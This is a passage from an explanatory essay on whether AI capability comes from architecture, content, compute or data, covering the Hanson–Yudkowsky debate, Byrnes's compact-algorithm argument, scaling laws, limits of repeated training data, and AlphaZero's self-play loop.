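In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate in 2011. Much of the argument was about whether a mind's power comes from its architecture, meaning its basic design and way of learning, or from its content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has built up.

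Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York is valuable because of its people and the many specific things they do, and better streets laid out in a desert would attract few of them. His historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had rare foresight, but his tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these build up slowly among many makers and users.

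For AI, Hanson pointed to Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat had started in 1984. Lenat's work on Eurisko, a program that modified itself, had convinced him that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. His team entered everyday facts into Cyc by hand as statements in formal logic. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson found this plan plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts.

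Yudkowsky thought Cyc had no real knowledge to import. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but nothing would connect its symbols to the world. Hanson replied that if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random one, you couldn't hold a conversation either.

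Language models have since shown that Hanson had a point. To a model, each token is only an arbitrary number, and if we shuffled the numbers before training, it would learn just as well. It learns from the patterns among the tokens. Yudkowsky was still right about Cyc, which had too few of those patterns to support much understanding. Cyc didn't fail for lack of bytes. Cycorp, Lenat's company, says Cyc has 25 million statements. At a guess of 50 bytes each, that is 1.25 gigabytes, more than the weights of the small GPT-2, which can at least write a fluent paragraph.

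In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that AI needed "probably about ten more insights" as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and later in the debate he suggested that one or two might be enough. His main evidence was a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas, and five million years is too short for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees have no science, and no amount of experience enables them to develop it.

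Hanson answered that the decisive human advantage was language, which let people pass on what they had learned. He argued that if somebody gave a group of humans better brains and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have much more accumulated knowledge. The two accounts are more compatible than the debate suggests. Some change in the brain was needed before culture could build up, and culture then produced most of the visible advances. We can't tell from the chimpanzee comparison how many more such changes remain to be found.

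Hanson and Yudkowsky both also expected an AI to need content. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets it by reading the internet very fast. Hanson admitted that the boundary between content and architecture was loose. If an improvement to a mind consists of a million little pieces, he would call it content, but Yudkowsky might call it architecture.

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", and that general improvements in architecture would add little. He wrote that AI usually advances when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. That describes the following decade well. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using two graphics cards made for video games and methods that mostly dated from the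 1980s and 1990s. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Nobody has come close to writing such a program, though that doesn't prove it is impossible.

Hanson was also right that content matters. The most general AI systems began by learning from a large share of everything people have written. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became superhuman at Go without seeing a human game. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a video game much messier than Go, did start by imitating human games.

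Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson clearly won the argument over how many insights AI would need. One design, the transformer, now handles text, images, speech and more, which fits Yudkowsky's belief that a simple idea can achieve a lot. It also fits Hanson's forecast that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread between projects. Developers have added many smaller refinements too, though *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the measured gain in training efficiency to a few changes whose benefit grows with compute. Overall, Hanson seems to have been right about the content a capable AI would need but wrong about how it would get it, since nearly all of it came through a learning algorithm rather than by hand.

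### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, explained this outcome in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to write down how good players think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then beat the statistical methods. Sutton found the lesson bitter because writing in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress later levels off.

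A program can need much less code when part of its work is learned. According to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, Google used a neural network to replace about 500,000 lines of translation code with about 500.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a strong argument against writing knowledge as code, but a much weaker one for the view that an AI needs only processing power and can do without the knowledge. Sutton named two methods that make good use of computation, search and learning, and learning needs data. A speech recogniser without hand-written phonetics still needs phonetic knowledge, which it learns from recordings and stores in its weights.

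The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected the same year, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still put a lot of knowledge into these supposedly general methods. For example, they design image networks so that a cat counts as a cat wherever it appears in the picture. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how much such design helps by using a transformer, which mostly lacks it, to recognise images. With 1.3 million training images, the transformer did slightly worse than comparable networks with the assumption built in. With about 300 million, it did better. So a few lines of well-chosen code could substitute for a lot of data when data was scarce, but no longer helped once there was plenty.

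### What fits in a genome

Biology offers a second comparison between code and learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need

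10^14 × 36 bits ≈ 450 terabytes

or 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay on the limits of self-improvement, puts the brain's capacity much lower, at about 10 terabytes. Even that is more than 13,000 times the genome.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could in principle specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, which would fit in about 8 kilobytes, and its genome can hold 25 megabytes. The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it can only supply rules for growing the brain and for changing it through experience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019).

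Yudkowsky had used the same figures in 2011. He estimated that at least 90% of the 750 megabytes was junk, and noted that the remaining genes had to build the whole body. He argued that the brain's design must therefore be simpler than the Windows Vista operating system, and concluded that a small number of powerful principles remained to be discovered.

Zador drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Animals can do too much soon after birth for learning to explain it. A foal, for example, can stand within hours. Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, and that these rules also make later learning fast. On this view, evolution did most of the training, and a newborn brain is more like a trained model than a random one. In 2024, Zador and colleagues showed that the idea can work in artificial networks. They compressed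 the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude into a "genome" that could generate a new network. Before any training, the new network sometimes performed almost as well as the original.

The size of the genome can't settle this dispute, so the evidence has to come from what brains do. A tenth of the genome is 75 megabytes, 2,500 times the length of nanoGPT's code, which is enough room for both a compact learning algorithm and a large stock of instincts.

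Some of that evidence favours a general learning algorithm. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed many features of a visual area. People born blind are as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need sight, even though vision makes up the great majority of the data that sighted brains receive.

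Other evidence shows that people rely heavily on prior knowledge when they start a new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer tell a ladder or a monster by its looks. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program driven by curiosity, because it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder was for. Adults could have got their knowledge from evolution or from childhood, and only knowledge from evolution would be evidence that a simple learning algorithm is not enough.

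### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

The most ambitious version of the argument for a compact algorithm comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives an old picture from the debate with Hanson, in which a small team builds a powerful AI on modest hardware in a basement. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People can found large companies and invent new sciences without outside help, so some algorithm can do these things.
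2. That algorithm is fairly simple. It fits in a genome, and the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times and starts out more or less random.
3. Nobody has found it. There are dozens of theories of the cortex, and none yields a simulation that can do what a cortex does.
4. The brain seems to do little enough calculation that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train an AI of human ability from scratch.

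Byrnes doesn't think language models will reach superintelligence, however large they become. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need at most 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent, even without improving itself.

Byrnes's estimates of training compute and training time are roughly consistent. He expects training to need less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, using GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as his reference. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, would finish in 2 million seconds, or 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. A single gaming card doing 10^14 operations a second would need about six years, so the basement version requires a further reduction in compute.

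Estimates of the brain's computation don't settle whether such savings are possible. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* starts from about 10^14 operations a second at the brain's connections, which it treats as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 chip operations. Over 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, these rates give totals of 10^23 to 10^25. The essay then adjusts for the slow memory of graphics cards and estimates 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure and about what GPT-4 used. If that is right, there may be no large saving to find.

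The same essay argues that evolution has already searched this space for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions in distantly related animals. It compares the search to programming an old Atari console, where programmers soon learned what the machine could do and no genius will ever get it to run a modern 3D game. This is a reasonable argument against the possibility of algorithms vastly better than the brain's, but it does little to counter Byrnes's central claim that the brain's algorithm is better than the ones we have.

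A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a simple algorithm isn't necessarily quick to develop. The core of a language model would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get from the early versions to the current ones. The commenter expected weak versions of a brain-like algorithm to come first too, probably running on huge clusters of chips, which would give the world warning. Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Byrnes replied that a half-finished copy may still do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice it until it was nearly complete. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) also discussed the long run of efficiency gains in language models. He thinks these gains reflect the models' dependence on data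 and compute, so a brain-like AI wouldn't need them.

Another dispute is over why AI systems need so much more data than people. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of this difference isn't evidence of a missing algorithm, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people, on top of whatever evolution supplied. The essay accepts that better algorithms exist but predicts that most ways of closing the gap will use more compute than current systems do.

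In the discussion below that essay, Byrnes offered a fairer comparison, in which an existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then 30 hours in a car. He says that no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, and that companies would surely have used one that could. The essay's author put the chance at 60% that a greatly enlarged version of an existing system could match a human driver after about two years of varied real driving. That system would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. The author thus concedes part of Byrnes's point, since two years is much more than 30 hours, but the memory requirement is a practical reason why nobody has built such a system.

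Byrnes's case against language models has weakened. He argued that they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. Systems that began by imitating text have since gone beyond that knowledge in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The brain may still have a better algorithm, but it is now harder to argue that we must find one before AI can go further.

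If Byrnes is right, a discovery that fits in a few pages of code would mean that existing data centres are far larger than they need to be to train any one AI. The AI would still have to learn almost everything else. In Byrnes's example, a superintelligence that had never come across cryptocurrency would have to spend a day reading about it and trying out the code before it could answer questions on the subject.

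## How compute, model size and data combine in training

If an AI has to learn most of what it can do, extra processors are worth only what they add to the learning. Researchers have measured this by training hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recording the loss of each. The results follow smooth curves called scaling laws. The best-known one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

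L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights in the model (usually called parameters), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can always tell which word a writer will use next. A/N^α is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little training data. The exponents α and β set how fast these extra losses shrink as the model and the data grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the size of the model cuts the extra loss from model size by about a fifth.

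Size and data together determine the training compute:

C = 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. By this estimate, training Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

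### How much data a bigger model needs

The rule for C lets a developer with a given amount of compute train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the first influential guidance on this choice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude, and that most new compute should go into larger models. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. A thousand times more compute would then call for only about 6.5 times more text, which fits the view that processors are what matters. The result influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

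Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula above. At the best split, a 1% larger model must reduce the loss by as much as 1% more data would, so

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Since α and β are close, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. With a thousand times more compute, a model should therefore be trained on about 32 times more text. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, an exam-style test covering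 many subjects. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

The disagreement came mostly from details of the earlier experiments. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. Their exponent for model size fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when they counted the calculation in the network's last layer, which is most of the computation in the smallest models. It fell to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, an opening phase of training with small steps, which had lasted longer than small models needed for their entire training. Tuning the other settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, which is Hoffmann's value. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the disagreement to Kaplan's use of small models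 and way of counting parameters, and adds that Kaplan's formula relating loss to compute omitted E.

Hoffmann's fit also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla and the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper. The fitting program had stopped before it found the best fit, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding the constants for publication added to the inaccuracy. The new fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla.

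Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, that this ratio hardly changed even though the reported model sizes could be off by up to 15%. Getting the split between model size and data somewhat wrong wastes little compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, estimate that the fitting method Meta used for Llama 3 overstated the best amount of text by about 60%, but that this wasted only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

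### A model without limit on a fixed amount of text

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens, can't get any more, and can buy as many processors as it likes. If the model reads the text once, the only way to use the extra compute is to make the model larger. As N grows, A/N^α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches

E + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a trillion tokens, (10^12)^0.28 is about 2,291, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,291 ≈ 0.18. Adding this to E gives a floor of about 1.87 for the loss. Ten times more text lowers the floor to about 1.78.

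| Parameters | Loss with 10^12 tokens | Loss with 10^13 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| 700 billion | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 7 trillion | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| unlimited | 1.87 | 1.78 |

On these figures, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens does as well as an infinitely large model trained on one trillion. Training the first takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1. No amount of compute would improve the second without more data.

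These small differences in loss matter. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7 points higher on MMLU. The gap between the two floors is larger, at 0.09.

The level of the floor is much less certain than the example suggests. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658), the floors become 1.90 and 1.85, so ten times more text lowers the loss by about half as much as in the example. A finite model trained on ten trillion tokens can still match an infinite one trained on a tenth of the text, but it needs about 310 billion parameters and half of Llama 3.1's compute. Both sets of constants were fitted to the same experiments, yet their values of E differ by more than the effect of the extra text. Nobody has trained a model anywhere near the floor, and the formula has a floor because it adds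 separate penalties for size and data.

### Reading the same text again

Training the model on the same text more than once is an obvious way round the floor, but Hoffmann's formula can't show how much this would help. In a single pass, D is both the amount of text and the number of tokens the model has trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the data penalty to both a limited number of training steps and a limited sample. Processors can supply more steps but not a larger sample, and experiments in which every token is new can't separate the two effects.

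Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran the first large set of experiments that could. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes. (A full pass through the data is called an epoch.) A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After that the benefit faded. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes, their formula replaces D with

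U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

where R* is a constant that came out at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and even endless repetition is never worth more than 16 times. If that held for a trillion tokens, it would lower the floor in the example from 1.87 to about 1.77, slightly better than a single pass through ten times more text.

That is a large gain from processors alone, but the formula overstates the benefit of repetition. In the formula, more passes never make a model worse, but in the experiments they sometimes did. Models trained on the same text too many times overfit, meaning they memorise details of that text that don't help with any other. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable changes to the training method to prevent this, and left it out of their formula.

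### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get if the text is fixed and compute is unlimited, which is the form of the question that matters most for the processor view. They used 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat more than the 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard, and judged every method by its loss on text left out of training.

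The researchers started with the usual approach of making more passes over the data and training larger models. Both lowered the loss at first and then raised it. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they chose the best number of passes for each. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

Their first improvement was a much stronger dose of a standard remedy called weight decay. At every step, it shrinks each weight slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if many parts of the text support it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. With so little text, the best values ran from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the larger ones, and larger models now always did better. With N in billions of parameters, the results followed

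L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The limit for an infinitely large model is therefore 3.43, a big improvement on 3.75. Most of that improvement doesn't require near-unlimited compute. The formula already gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, so making the model any larger would gain less than 0.04.

The second improvement was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. The models differ only in their random starting numbers and the order of the training text, but each seems to pick up different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The researchers then adjusted the training settings and found that ensembles did best when their members had less weight decay and more passes over the data, although these settings made each model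 worse on its own. Finally, they estimated how well ensembles would do if both the number of models and the size of each grew without limit.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | How they got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach at its best | 3.75 | measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | extrapolated |
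| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 | extrapolated twice |

A loss of 3.75 corresponds to a typical probability of 2.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.17 corresponds to 4.2%. The usual approach would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The gain measured directly was smaller, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each together giving the same improvement as 3.75 times as much text.

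An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every member has to make a prediction for every token. To avoid running a whole ensemble, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a new model is trained on the output of existing ones. They trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models with a loss of 3.32. The single model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size without distillation, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same size also produced a better model than the original. The generated text added no new information about the world, so the gains came from using extra computation to learn more from the same 200 million tokens.

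These results may not hold at a realistic scale, since Llama 3.1 trained on 75,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings, and their fitted curves predict that the savings will continue. However, each curve is fitted to only four amounts of text, and only the points for the usual approach were measured. The points for strong weight decay and for ensembles are themselves extrapolations. A test on mathematics gives some practical support. An ensemble of eight models, each given extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the usual way scored 39.2%. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because the researchers tuned the settings for the small dataset and not for the large one.

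These gains needed compute, but the usual approach would still have stopped at 3.75 even with unlimited processors. Changes to the learning algorithm lowered that floor and made additional compute useful. The limit for a fixed body of text therefore depends partly on the training method, and part of an apparent shortage of data comes from a lack of good methods for using it.

### When more compute makes a model worse

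Several papers in 2026 replaced Muennighoff's formula with ones that allow for overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat a repeated token as useful practice that also does some damage. They keep Hoffmann's formula, count every repeated token in D as if it were new, and add a penalty that in its simplest form is

P · (R − 1) · N/U

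The damage grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can memorise a small text more easily. The constant P depends on how the model is trained. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues gained so much from the same change.

They also tested the formulas by training the model that each one gives for 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Hoffmann's formula gives 700 million parameters and 10 passes through the data, Muennighoff's gives 950 million and 7, and the new one gives 2.2 billion and 3. The new formula's model made the best predictions, with a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for Hoffmann's and 19.3 for Muennighoff's. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.) So when text is scarce, extra compute should go into a larger model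 sooner than into more passes.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of each pass more directly, by comparing every model trained on repeated text with one trained on new text and one stopped after a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. About a quarter of the comparable models trained on repeated text ended up worse than if they had stopped after one pass, which no formula of Muennighoff's type can represent.

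For a fixed text of 500 million tokens, their fitted formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. Using more compute than that, in any way, makes the model worse. The training run takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip at full speed would finish in three-quarters of an hour. With that method and that text, a single data centre would already have thousands of times more processing power than anyone could use.

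Chai and Xiong kept most of the training method the same throughout, however, and the difference from Kim's results probably lies there. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also find that beyond a certain size the best loss gets worse even with infinite compute. They give the following formula, with T for all tokens seen, including repeats, and L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

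L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

Unlimited compute can remove the middle term of h by raising T. It can also reduce the first term by raising N, but this increases the last term, so each amount of text has a best model size. Bryant and Liu say their constants hold for one training method at a time. When Kim and colleagues chose a new weight decay for each size, their loss kept falling, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The loss therefore either starts to rise or levels off as the model grows, depending on how carefully researchers tune the method, and in both cases it stays well above what more text would allow.

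Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a different fault in Hoffmann's formula. Because it adds the penalties for size and data separately, it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their experiments, with 100 million to 400 million tokens and well-chosen weight decay, large models gained more. They proposed

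L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

in which whichever is scarcer, parameters or text, has most of the influence, and ρ sets how sharply one takes over from the other. The typical error fell from 0.027 to 0.008, and the formula also fitted Kim's results much better than Hoffmann's did. A model without limit still reaches a floor that depends on U. Xu and colleagues could lower that floor a little by hiding random words in some of the training text, which was worth about 1.3 times the data.

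A good fit over a narrow range is weak evidence about limits far outside that range. With unlimited text and model size, the formula from Xu and colleagues gives a loss of 0.306, while Kim's curves give 1.89 to 1.96 for similar web text. A loss of 0.306 would mean that the model typically assigns a probability of about 74% to the correct next token, which is hard to believe for human writing.

The value of endless repetition is also uncertain. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) kept Muennighoff's type of formula but let R*, which sets that value, vary with the model and the text. It came out much lower for larger projects. By their constants, endless repetition of 12 billion tokens is worth at most about four extra copies of that text to a model with 600 million parameters, the largest size they trained. If the trend continued to 50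 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, endless repetition would be worth only about 0.65 of an extra copy. The floor of 1.87 would then fall to about 1.85, rather than to the 1.77 that follows from Muennighoff's constant. Chai and Xiong dispute part of this trend. They found that repeats hold their value better when a model has more training tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Chai and Xiong also argue that reading the value off a fitted formula turns small errors in the loss into large errors in the value. Their direct comparison seems the safer method, but the largest model in it had only 361 million parameters. The value of repetition to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters remains a guess.

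When a developer has a fixed amount of text, the first few training passes over it are nearly as good as training on new text. Better methods could make the text go perhaps two to five times further than the usual approach. After that, the measured loss stops falling or starts to rise.

### How much text there is

This matters only if text is scarce. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published the most widely used estimate in 2024. They put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and some repeated use in training. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

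Published figures for single models are still well below that. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, some of them generated by other models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for one version of Llama 4, including images. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish these figures for their leading models, so the largest amount anyone has used may be higher.

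Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by only 3% a year, while the compute used for training grows fourfold. If developers follow Hoffmann's rule, they would need twice as much text each year, so a training set of 40 trillion tokens would grow to 320 trillion in three years. Hoffmann's projections give a similar figure, 292 trillion tokens, for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP, about 460 times the compute used for Llama 3.1.

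*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes that "in the long run, compute will not be the bottleneck", because developers can always add chips or train for longer, while the web grows only at a roughly steady pace. This fits the experiments fairly well for learning from existing human text. The argument is weaker for intelligence in general, because developers can also have models write new training data or practise on problems with checkable answers.

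Past forecasts of a data shortage also predicted it too soon. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Training sets kept growing, partly because developers learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough that they no longer depended on books and encyclopedias for high-quality text.

Using the whole stock might not lower the average loss by much. With Hoffmann's constants, the floor for 300 trillion tokens is about 1.73, only 0.04 above E, and with the corrected constants the gap is about 0.01. A model with a loss that close to E could still lack a lot of useful knowledge, because the average depends mostly on common words and familiar subjects. A fact that appears on a single web page barely affects it, even if the fact is important to someone.

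Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total suggests. After filtering, one large web collection holds only around 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, half of what Kim and colleagues used in their main experiment. Medical text and high-quality mathematics are also scarce. A model trained only on Slovenian text would already be limited by data, and the processors needed to reach that limit would fit in one room.

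## How computation can produce its own training data

Developers who have used up the available text can have their processors generate more training data. The clearest success is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which learned only from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from a neural network with random weights:

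1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search tries out continuations from that position, 800 times for every move played. It uses the network to choose which moves to follow and to judge the positions they lead to.
3. The program counts how often the search went through each possible move. These shares, π, are usually a better guide than p, so the program uses them to choose moves for both players.
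4. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z.
5. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network plays the next games.

In step 2, the search always follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average forecast after that move so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search begins with moves the network favours and shifts to those that have turned out well. In step 5, training minimises

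(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + k · (sum of the squared weights)

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, and the second penalises rating the moves differently from the search. The third, which contains the constant k, is a form of weight decay, the method that helped Kim and colleagues when text was scarce.

Suppose the network gives only 2% to a move that checkmates at once. The search will probably try that move at some point, find from the rules that it wins, and keep returning to it. If π then gives the move 90%, training raises the network's 2%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the mate a higher probability from the start, and the search can work on how to reach such positions. The search therefore provides the examples of better moves that the network could otherwise have learned from human games, and the rules determine the results.

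| Game | Training time | Games played | Time to pass an earlier champion program | 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

In the matches, AlphaZero played Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi and, at Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Chess programmers objected that the time limits and small memory put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In a fairer match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

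Most of the hardware produced data, with 5,000 of Google's older AI chips generating the games and 64 newer ones training the network. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But each game needed its own training run, and the loop relied on three conditions that board games meet unusually well:

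- **Exact rules.** The search must know what each move leads to. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to predict this for itself, but it still had to practise in games that enforced the rules.
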